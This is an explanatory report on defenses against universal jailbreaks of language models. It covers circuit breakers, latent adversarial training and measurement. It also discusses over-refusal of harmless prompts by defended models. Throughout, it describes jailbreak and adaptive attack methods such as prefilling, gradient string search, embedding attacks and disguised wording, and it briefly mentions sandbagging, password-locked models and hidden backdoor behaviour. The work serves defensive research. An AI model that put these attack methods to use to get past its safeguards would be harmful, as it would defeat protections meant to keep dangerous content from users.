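# Circuit Breakers, Latent Adversarial Training and Constitutional Classifiers as Defenses against Universal Jailbreaks

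## Universal jailbreaks and how defenses against them are measured

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model produce content that its developer trained or configured it to withhold. The targets are large language models, which learn to write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from very large collections of human writing. Those collections include a good deal of chemistry, biology and computer security, so a capable model can explain things that its developer would rather it did not explain to everybody. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a domain. Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and constitutional classifiers are defenses against such attacks that researchers proposed in 2024 and 2025.

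### Refusal training and its gaps

The usual protection is refusal training. After a model learns to predict text, its developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples that includes harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer then has people or another model look for harmful requests that the model still answers, and adds the successful attacks to the next round of training. This changes how the model tends to respond to requests that resemble the ones it learned to decline, but the knowledge stays in the model. A helpful-only model, which is a version without refusal training, will answer the same questions in full.

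A jailbreak works by making a forbidden request look unlike the requests a model learned to refuse. The model also learned to follow instructions, and Kumari, in the newspaper primer *Explained*, attributes jailbreaks to the gap between following instructions and refusing forbidden requests. If a forbidden request looks enough like an ordinary task, the model may comply.

Adding more examples closes only some of these gaps. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe preliminary experiments at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which they fine-tuned a model on successful attacks. What the model learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. They add that this kind of training leaves models vulnerable to several published universal jailbreaks.

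### What makes a jailbreak universal

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably bypasses safeguards "on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and elicits highly detailed, specific harmful information. They were concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and with non-experts whom a model might bring close to expert competence. Non-experts cannot check technical claims, so they need reliable answers. Building a weapon takes many steps, so the jailbreak has to work on nearly all the questions that come up, and a single leaked answer is not enough. The answers also need enough detail to act on, because general knowledge won't get someone through a laboratory procedure.

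Sharma and colleagues roughly quantify this with a simple model of a process in which every one of many steps must succeed. The attacker completes a step with probability 95% if the AI's answer is as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50% if it is half as detailed, and 5% otherwise. Over 50 steps, an attacker who gets full detail every time has about an 8% chance of finishing (0.95^50). If one of the 50 answers is withheld, the chance drops to 0.4%. If every answer is half as detailed, it is less than one in a quadrillion. The model is not a forecast, because the step probabilities are assumptions and real people recover from mistakes by asking again. It illustrates why these researchers care much more about a strategy that keeps working than about an isolated failure.

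Other groups define universal jailbreaks differently, which matters when comparing their counts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) uses the term in an older, narrower sense, for a single input, such as a fixed string of text, that works when added to any harmful question. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests new models, applies the term in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* to techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of current models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up work, counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" any attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of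 eight target questions. An attack that succeeded on exactly six of the eight would meet Anthropic's threshold but not FAR.AI's, because its success rate would be exactly 75%, even before any difference in grading.

### Where a defense can act

A developer can defend against jailbreaks by intervening on the model's weights, on its representations, or outside the model. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and refusal training changes them directly. The representations are the vectors of activations that the model computes for each token at each layer. Outside the model, a separate filter can read the conversation and block disallowed content.

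Circuit breakers fine-tune a model to disrupt the representations it relies on when it produces harmful text. Latent adversarial training teaches the model to behave well while an optimizer perturbs its internal activations. A constitutional classifier is a filter trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

These places overlap in practice. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both change the model's weights, although their training targets its representations, and some newer classifiers include a small probe that reads the guarded model's activations. Still, the location affects what a defense can do. A developer can retrain a filter after a new attack without changing the model behind it, but the filter protects the model only when people use it through the developer's service, because anyone with the weights can run the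 model without the filter.

### The measures

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content as judged by a stated grader. It depends heavily on which attempts are counted. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude models that had refusal training but no filter on two sets of attacks. The success rate was about 14% on a sample of prompts from human red teamers (people a developer authorizes to attack a system to find its weaknesses) and 86% on a set of automatically generated jailbreaks. The two tests used different questions and grading bars, but the gap comes mainly from the prompts. The red teamers had often reworded their questions until little harm remained in them, and even a helpful-only model gave a qualifying answer to their prompts only about 16% of the time. For the automatic set, the researchers had first removed every prompt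 that failed against a helpful-only model.

Attack success rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate on ordinary traffic, the share of everyday requests that the defense blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Nearly all of these refusals are false alarms. The prototype that Anthropic first had outside red teamers test refused about 44% of traffic, too much for any commercial service. Published refusal rates are hard to compare because some are totals and others are increases over the unguarded model, and some are measured on a company's live traffic and others on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An average can also hide differences between topics. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals among chemistry questions than in traffic overall.

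A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between the two rates. Suppose a filter scores every exchange from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold. Its operator tests it on 1,000 known jailbreaks and a day's traffic of one million ordinary exchanges.

| Threshold | Jailbreaks missed | Ordinary exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 (20%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| 0.7 | 80 (8%) | 500 (0.05%) |
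| 0.5 | 30 (3%) | 4,000 (0.4%) |
| 0.2 | 5 (0.5%) | 60,000 (6%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops 25 more of the test jailbreaks but causes 56,000 more false alarms a day. A better filter would reduce both missed jailbreaks and false alarms, so the filter is no better at 0.2 than at 0.5. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set their main classifiers' thresholds so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and then compared how well the systems resisted jailbreaks.

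The percentage of missed jailbreaks is also a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. At a threshold of 0.5, each attempt has a 3% chance of getting through. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success, but a single strategy would have almost no chance of getting through on eight questions out of ten. Attempts are not independent, because a disguise that gets past the filter on one question will often get past it on the next, and attackers look for such disguises.

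Several groups measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute times its own experts, and found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, Xander Davies attributes such gains to targeted investment by developers rather than to the models' growing capability. Cunningham and colleagues count the vulnerabilities found per thousand red-team queries and the hours each took to find. Timm and colleagues measure effort in dollars. With their toolkit, random search found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For models where the search found none, they give a statistical lower bound on the cost. That bound applies only to their toolkit, which leaves out attacks that adapt by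 querying the live target. Hour counts are imprecise, since they usually rely on self-reports or estimates from usage logs.

There is no common scale yet for rating the severity of jailbreaks. According to Kumari, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first framework for doing so, but it covers cybersecurity safeguards.

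The remaining measure is computing overhead, the extra computation a defense requires. Sharma and colleagues estimated an overhead of 23.7% for one pair of classifiers, using token counts from real traffic and their company's prices. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing costs, but relative to their own earlier classifier, not the guarded model, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

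### Deciding whether an answer counts

When there are thousands of replies, a language model usually judges whether each one is a successful jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues had a model grade replies against a rubric for each forbidden question. To build the rubric, they sampled five answers from a helpful-only model, had a language model list the key phrases by topic, and merged the lists. The grader model then counted how many of the topics a reply covered. Helpful-only answers typically cover only about two-thirds of the rubric, so their average became the baseline. In the paid red-teaming program, a reply counted as a jailbreak if it reached half of that baseline. In the automated tests, a quarter was enough, provided that the reply covered at least two topics and another model judged that it answered the original question. For example, if a rubric has twelve topics and helpful-only answers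 cover eight on average, a reply needs four topics to count under the first rule and two under the second.

This kind of grading can produce false positives, where a useless reply gets credit, and false negatives, where a dangerous reply is missed. False positives were common in the red-teaming program, where participants scored points with very long replies full of tangential technical material, or by rewording a question into something innocuous. False negatives can occur when a reply describes a workable route that none of the sampled answers mentioned, or when its wording is disguised. To reduce false negatives, the automated tests first had a model rewrite disguised replies in plain English. Sharma and colleagues concede that their rubrics had trouble distinguishing general knowledge from actionable instructions.

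Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automated graders are themselves machine-learning models, so an attack can learn to fool the grader instead of the defense. For this reason, they checked all of their own successful attacks by hand. A grading threshold set relative to an unguarded model's answers also shifts with that model's ability, since half the detail of an unguarded answer is more worrying when the unguarded model is more capable in chemistry.

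### What the attacker knows

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights, can observe internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, either as text alone or as text with the model's probabilities for each token. Users of a chat service normally see only the text, while anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access.

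An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense. Black-box attacks can also be adaptive, since the attacker may know how the defense works. Sharma and colleagues, for example, described their system's architecture to the red teamers who were trying to break it.

Researchers learned to insist on adaptive attacks from a decade of failed defenses for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but that the classifier labels wrongly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting such images, and how Athalye and colleagues then showed that seven of nine defenses accepted at one 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues got around all seven, which hid the signal that the attack algorithm follows but left the classifier's mistakes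 in place.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined, which came from leading conferences and claimed white-box robustness. One defense replaced a standard component of the network with a discontinuous function, so that tiny changes to the image made the outputs jump and the gradient became useless. Tramèr and colleagues instead followed a smoothed gradient estimated from 20,000 small perturbations of the image, which reduced accuracy under attack from 50% to 0.16%. Another defense, an ensemble of models that voted on the label, had a reported accuracy of 57% under attack, which they reduced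 to 5%.

Researchers were already running adaptive tests, but the paper found that these tests were incomplete. Inventors of a new defense commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier one, without asking how the new defense differed. Tramèr and colleagues published their whole working process for each case, including failed hypotheses, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defense needs its own. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the resulting guidelines with raising standards and keeping many weak defenses from gaining attention. It also names adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself, as one of the few approaches that keep any advantage under adaptive testing. Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to a language model's internal activations.

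Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models then went back to weaker tests. Most jailbreak defenses were being tested against fixed lists of old prompts, or against generic attack algorithms given little compute. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, including circuit breakers, with methods tuned to each one. Most of the twelve had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

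Their standard is strict. They assume an attacker with ample computing power and ask only whether a defense holds, not how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors offers no real security in the cryptographic sense. The effort measures instead assume that a filter that takes a specialist many hours to break will still stop most of the people whom Sharma and colleagues worry about. Both positions are reasonable, but they assume different attackers.

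The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so perfect protection is not a sensible standard. A developer might still defend well against a defined category of forbidden content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, because it can accept more false alarms and computation there than it could across all content. The open questions are how robust such a defense can be, how much it would burden ordinary users, and how well it would withstand a novice using other people's prompts, a paid expert with weeks to work, an automated search, or someone with access to the model's weights.

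## Circuit breakers: the method and its authors' tests

An attacker can word a forbidden request in endless ways, and refusal training covers only some of them. But however the request is worded, the model's activations should look similar whenever it writes the harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed disrupting those activations, so that a prompt that gets past the model's refusals produces nonsense instead of an answer. The researchers, from the security company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, released the paper in June 2024 and presented it later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

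According to Zou and colleagues, refusal training teaches a model to enter a refusing state, but any attack that avoids that state can still reach the harmful ones. Adversarial training repairs specific vulnerabilities, and filters reduce the model's exposure to attacks. Zou and colleagues wanted to remove the hazard itself, the model's ability to produce harmful output. They also argue that a long answer gives the defender many chances to act, because the attacker must keep control of the model at every step.

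The method builds on representation engineering, which finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as refusal and uses them to monitor or steer the model. It also extends RMU, a technique for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge by pushing its activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector.

### Representation rerouting step by step

The main version, representation rerouting, needs two sets of example texts. The first contains harmful text that should trigger the disruption. To build it, the researchers had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then dropped any that closely resembled their test questions. The second, the retain set, contains text on which the model should behave as before. It includes ordinary instructional conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that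 look harmful.

When a model that already refuses well reads a harmful request, its activations may be those that precede a refusal, which the method is not meant to disrupt. The researchers therefore removed the requests from some of the harmful examples and kept only the answers. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, this cut the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not weaken the model's existing tendency to refuse. Without those refusals, the attack success rate was even lower, at 0.6%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following graded out of 10, fell from 8.0 to 7.7.

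Training compares the activations of two versions of the model on the same text. One is the original, with its weights frozen. The other is a copy with low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices and the only weights that training adjusts.

For a token in a harmful text, let h be the original model's activation vector at a chosen layer and h′ the copy's vector at the same place. The rerouting loss is

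rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Training lowers the loss by turning h′ away from h until the two are at right angles. Because of the max function, turning it further does not lower the loss. Real activation vectors have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the original vector is h = (3, 4), which has length 5.

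| Copy's vector h′ | h · h′ | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (8, −6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −5) | −20 | −0.8 | 0 |

The copy starts out identical to the original, so the loss starts at 1. The loss reaches zero at (4, −3). Because cosine similarity ignores length, it is also zero at (8, −6), which points the same way but is twice as long. In practice, the researchers found that the copy's vectors often became much longer once the disruption began, although the training did not require this.

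For a token in the retain set, let g and g′ be the two models' vectors. The retain loss is the distance between them:

retain loss = ‖g − g′‖.

If g = (2, 1) and the copy has drifted to g′ = (2.3, 1.4), the loss is the length of (0.3, 0.4), which is 0.5. Unlike the rerouting loss, this one penalizes changes in length as well as direction, so it trains the copy to match the original's activations exactly on harmless text.

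Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights change as it goes on. At step t of T,

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss,

where α is a constant, 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral. With α = 10, the weights are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Halfway through, it is worth letting a harmless vector drift by up to 0.3 to bring a harmful one's cosine down by 0.1. By the end, the same gain is worth a drift of only 0.1. Training therefore breaks the harmful representations first and then repairs damage to everything else.

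The same adapters act on all text, so the copy can satisfy both losses only if its computation changes when the text resembles the harmful set and stays the same otherwise. In effect, training builds into the model a detector of harmful text that triggers the disruption.

The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to layer 20. When they compared the two versions of Llama 3 on a harmful text, the activations were nearly the same at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards. There is no general rule for picking layers. In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which uses circuit breakers as a baseline on six model families, the range of layers differs from model to model.

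Training took 150 steps with 16 examples each, about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Unlike a separate filter, the finished model needs no extra computation in use. Its reply to a successful attack typically starts out compliant and then turns into meaningless text. In some cases Zou and colleagues examined, the break came before the model had written a word of its own, and in one with disguised wording it came only after the model had begun to answer. They report that the switch to nonsense usually comes before the model reveals anything harmful.

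They also tried other targets for the harmful vectors. On Llama 3, training failed when they pushed the vectors towards a fixed random vector, as RMU does, and using a new random vector at each step gave an attack success rate of 9.7%, against 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, the random targets gave lower attack success rates than the cosine loss (2.8% and 6.1% against 7.0%) but also lower MT-Bench scores. The cosine loss is therefore a compromise between robustness and capability, and it was more stable across the two models.

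### Results on language models

The main test used HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests with a standard set of attacks and a classifier that grades each reply as harmful or not. The researchers checked the classifier's judgments by hand. They compared the two original models, which had only their developers' fine-tuning, with the versions that had circuit breakers. For Mistral, they also tested R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG. This attack, one of those in the test, uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

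| Attack | Mistral 7B, original | R2D2 (adversarial training) | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP (transferred) | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
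| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translated requests | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Representation attack | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

AutoDAN, TAP and PAIR are programs that write readable jailbreak prompts. Prefilling requires being able to write the opening of the model's reply, which some commercial services have allowed. Two other attacks directly change the model's input vectors or internal activations, so they require access to its weights.

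Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3. R2D2 did better against GCG, which it had trained on, and against translated requests, but was far weaker against PAIR, TAP and prefilling. The researchers expected this pattern from a defense tied to one attack. With circuit breakers, the most successful attack on Mistral was PAIR, which succeeded 23.3% of the time and needs no access to the weights.

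Circuit breakers hardly changed capability. MT-Bench scores went from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge test, went from 59.1% to 58.9% on Mistral and from 65.6% to 65.0% on Llama 3. R2D2 scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench, though its 61.3% on MMLU was higher than the original Mistral's score. R2D2 is not directly comparable, because it had gone through supervised fine-tuning only and was not made by adding adversarial training to the same chat model.

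The researchers also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Its average attack success rate was 0.8%, and only the input-embedding attack succeeded. It scored higher than the original Llama 3 on both MT-Bench and a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. The drop in attack success rate from 38.1% to 0.8% is a little under fifty-fold, smaller than the reduction of about two orders of magnitude that the researchers report.

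It is hard to judge resistance to universal jailbreaks from these numbers. Most of the attacks involve searching for a separate prompt for each request, and HarmBench's yes-or-no grade does not measure whether an answer has enough detail to act on. Prefilling and the representation attack are the closest to universal jailbreaks in the table because they apply much the same intervention to every request. They were also the most successful attacks on the original Llama 3, and circuit breakers reduced their success rates to 3.3% and 8.7%, respectively. However, the researchers used a generic form of prefilling and acknowledge that a version tailored to each request can be stronger.

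The attacks were also easier to withstand than they look. The gradient-based ones aim for a reply that opens by agreeing to the request, which works well against a refusal-trained model because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. A circuit-breaker model can open with agreement and still break down a sentence later, so an attack that only secures the opening does not test the later part of the reply, where the defense acts. The researchers chose their training settings using stored attack cases from HarmBench's validation set, so the design was not entirely independent of the attacks, though the training data did not include them. They report no error bars.

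### Harmless requests

Zou and colleagues measured refusals on ordinary traffic using 500 harmless English requests from WildChat. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained typical refusal phrases or, for circuit-breaker models, was gibberish. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. R2D2 refused 10.6%, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused 20.6%.

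The increase on Llama 3 is about 20 extra refusals in 500 requests, or 4%. The researchers consider this modest compared with Claude 3 Opus, but it is large for a service with millions of users. It is also far above the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed each of their main classifiers.

The average also doesn't show which prompts the models refuse. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, tested the released circuit-breaker models on prompts from the WildJailbreak collection that look suspicious but have no harmful intent. The original Llama 3 complied with 92.0% of them and the circuit-breaker version with 52.4%. For Mistral, compliance fell from 100% to 82.0%. On XSTest, the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 complied as often as the original, but XSTest was part of its retain set, so that result is weak evidence of how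 it handles questions it had not seen.

Yousefpour and colleagues also trained their own circuit-breaker version of Llama 3. It complied with 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and its average attack success rate was 8.6%, against 8.0% for the released model. Their training data drew on WildJailbreak, which probably explains much of the improvement. The false alarms seem to depend mainly on what the retain set covers, and a developer can extend it. For a bounded category, the retain set would need many harmless questions close to the forbidden ones.

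### Images and agents

Zou and colleagues then applied rerouting to LLaVA-NeXT, a version of Mistral 7B that also takes images. They left the image encoder unchanged and trained only the language part, on synthetic examples that paired photographs with harmful requests about them. They tested the model on 133 harmful pairs of text and image, and people graded the replies. The attacker had the weights and could alter each pixel slightly to steer the model towards compliance.

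Circuit breakers cut the compliance rate from 77.4% to 2.3% without an attack, and from 91.0% to 14.3% with altered images. A written instruction to avoid harmful answers cut compliance to 12.0% without an attack but did not help against altered images, where the model complied 96.2% of the time. Scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within half a point. The result is striking because defenses for image classifiers have often failed, but an attacker on a classifier only needs to flip one label, while here the attacker has to get a whole harmful answer out of the model. The researchers note that circuit breakers offer no protection when the attacker only wants a wrong label, because no label is harmful in itself.

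The last test was on agents, models that act by calling software functions, such as one that sends an email. The researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions. Llama 3 complied with 58% of them when asked directly and 82% when the system forced its reply to begin with a function call. A safety instruction alone reduced these rates to 29% and 78%, while circuit breakers reduced them to 8% and 14%. With circuit breakers, the model's score on a standard test of function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

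### Does the defense depend on the attack?

Zou and colleagues call their method "attack-agnostic" because they argue that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicits it. If so, a defender would need to cover only a well-defined set of outputs and could ignore the endless set of inputs.

Circuit breakers depend on harmful answers producing similar activations, however the attacker obtained them. If the model can write the same content in an unusual format while its activations at layers 10 and 20 lie far from the training examples, nothing triggers the disruption. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this on 159 HarmBench requests. They changed the formatting or language of each request and answer, then compared how far the defense moved the activations on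 the changed text and on the plain text. A ratio of 1 means the two shifts are equal. For the worst variant of each request, the ratio averaged 0.63 by ordinary distance and 0.49 by cosine distance, so the rerouting carries over only partly to changed text. A shift half as large may still ruin an answer, and in the original tests translated requests succeeded only 3.5% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breakers.

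The disruption must also survive an attacker who looks for ways around it. The rerouting training uses harmful text that the model reads in the ordinary way, so it doesn't cover activations that an optimizer finds by searching for a gap. The input-embedding and representation attacks were meant to approximate this worst case. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100% success rate with a different embedding attack.

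Finally, the harmful set must cover the content the developer wants to block. The researchers sorted their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six, averaging over six attacks. The Llama 3 model trained only on chemical and biological examples had an attack success rate of 1.6% in that category and between 33% and 73% in the other five. When Llama 3 was trained on one of the other categories instead, attacks succeeded on 21% to 51% of chemical and biological requests. Protection carried over better on Mistral, where attacks succeeded on 3% to 21% of chemical and biological requests after training on another category, and on 0.4% after training on that category itself.

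So attack independence, where it holds, does not extend to new kinds of content. This is mostly not a problem for a developer that wants to block one bounded category, because it can supply examples of that category. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples gave very low attack success rates within that set's category against these attacks.

Later work suggests that circuit breakers suppress a model's ability to produce harmful output, contrary to the broader claim that they remove it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes experiments on models trained to answer test questions well only when the prompt contains a password. In an ordinary password-locked model, a fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden accuracy. After the researchers rerouted the representations that the model used without the password, the same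 change recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The knowledge was still there, because the rerouted model answered almost as well as the original when given the password, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary lock. Rerouting therefore made the knowledge hard to recover by these methods, but someone who has the weights can keep looking for another way.

### Versions that change the loss

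Representation bending, which Yousefpour and colleagues published in April 2025, replaces the cosine similarity with plain differences between vectors. Its loss is

½‖s‖ − α‖u‖ − βC + γK.

Here s is the change that training has made to the activations on safe text and u is the change on unsafe text, so the first two terms keep s small and make u large. C is the average similarity among the new model's activations on different harmful prompts. Raising C draws these activations towards a single direction, so that the model gives a consistent refusal instead of random text. K measures how far the model's output probabilities on safe prompts have moved from the original's. Over eight attack benchmarks, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 was 3.1% for the new model, 8.0% for the released circuit-breaker model and 34.0% for the original. The corresponding rates on Mistral were 3.2%, 11.7%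 and 60.6%.

The second term has no lower bound, because the loss keeps falling as the unsafe vectors move further away. Simko and colleagues note that training can diverge unless it is stopped at the right moment. They also found that the released model scored 49% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75% for the original Llama 3. Yousefpour and colleagues had not reported this serious loss of accuracy.

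Simko and colleagues proposed another loss, in June 2025. They prove that the circuit-breaker loss is a special case of theirs, and they list two things it lacks: nothing in it separates the new harmful representations from the new harmless ones, and nothing draws the harmful ones together. Their triplet loss compares distances instead of fixing them. For a harmful text it is

max(0, d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m),

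where d is a distance, p is the average of the new harmful vectors in the batch and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once h′ is closer to p than to its old position h by at least m, so there is a natural place to stop. A matching term keeps harmless vectors near their old positions and away from p.

The next table compares the defenses on Llama 3 under an embedding attack on 41 requests. It counts the most harmful reply from the six settings tried on each request. HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness on a finer scale, graded the same replies.

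| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Circuit breakers | 90% | 29% | 75% |
| Representation bending | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| Triplet loss | 66% | 12% | 74% |
| Triplet loss with adversarial examples | 76% | 5% | 75% |

The graders' results differ most for models whose replies become incoherent partway through. According to Simko and colleagues, HarmBench's classifier often bases its label on the opening words, so a reply that begins by complying and then turns into nonsense may count as a successful attack. For a defense that works by making the model produce nonsense, the choice of grader can change the measured attack success rate threefold.

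The method in the last row adds a step because a refusal-trained model rarely activates its harmful representations in response to a plain harmful request. Simko and colleagues inserted a small network between two layers, trained it to push the model into harmful answers, and used the resulting activations as harder examples for the defense. This raised training time to as much as 12 hours on one processor, and they doubt that the method would scale easily to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They took the idea of attacking the model's internal activations during training from work on latent adversarial training.

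## Latent adversarial training: the method and its authors' tests

At each step of latent adversarial training, an optimizer searches for changes to the model's activations that make it misbehave, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite those changes. Circuit breakers, by contrast, do not train on the unusual activations that an attacker might find by such a search.

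### From inputs to activations

Latent adversarial training is a variant of adversarial training, which became a standard defense for image classifiers. For each training image, an optimizer searches for the small change to the pixels that causes the largest error, and the model then trains on the altered image with the correct label. But the model learns to withstand mostly the kind of attack it trained on, as R2D2 did with GCG.

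Adversarial training sometimes backfires. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier to resist small pixel changes and found that most versions became more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. They also cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training strengthened a hidden harmful behavior in a language model.

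Finding adversarial strings for a language model takes a lot of computation. Text consists of separate tokens, so an optimizer can't change a word slightly and follow the gradient, as it can with a pixel, and has to search for each string instead.

Casper and colleagues argue that it is easier to search for failures inside the model than to search through prompts. There are far too many possible prompts to check, but a model compresses them into the much smaller set of concepts it uses to predict its output. Changing the activations may therefore trigger a failure without anyone finding the prompt that would cause it. Some of the activations the search reaches correspond to no possible input, so the model trains against more than a user could do. The researchers accept this because they want protection from failures nobody has foreseen, not from attackers who can edit activations. They credit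 Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn, who wrote about the idea between 2019 and 2022, and other researchers had already tried versions of it on image classifiers.

### The inner search and the outer update

Let f be the part of the model up to a chosen layer and g the rest, so that the output for an input x is g(f(x)). Let y be the desired output, L the loss (which is high when the output is wrong) and θ the model's weights. Ordinary adversarial training solves

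min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(g(f(x + δ)), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and latent adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The only difference is where the perturbation δ enters. The inner problem searches for the δ of length at most ε that increases the loss most, and the outer problem updates the weights to reduce the loss under that δ. Training alternates between the two.

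In a toy model, a harmful request produces the activations h = (2, 1), and the remaining layers multiply h by w = (0.6, 0.8) to get a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns this score into an 88% probability of refusing. If the perturbation's length is bounded by 3, the most damaging perturbation is (−1.8, −2.4), which points directly opposite to w. It lowers the score to −1 and the probability of refusing to 27%.

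The outer update then has to raise the 27% probability of refusal under attack by changing the earlier layers, so that the same request produces activations further along w. Doubling w would raise the probability of refusal without an attack to 98%, but it would also double the effect of the perturbation, so the probability under attack would fall to 12%. With the original w and h = (3.8, 3.4), the score is 5, the same perturbation lowers it to 2, and the model refuses with 88% probability under attack.

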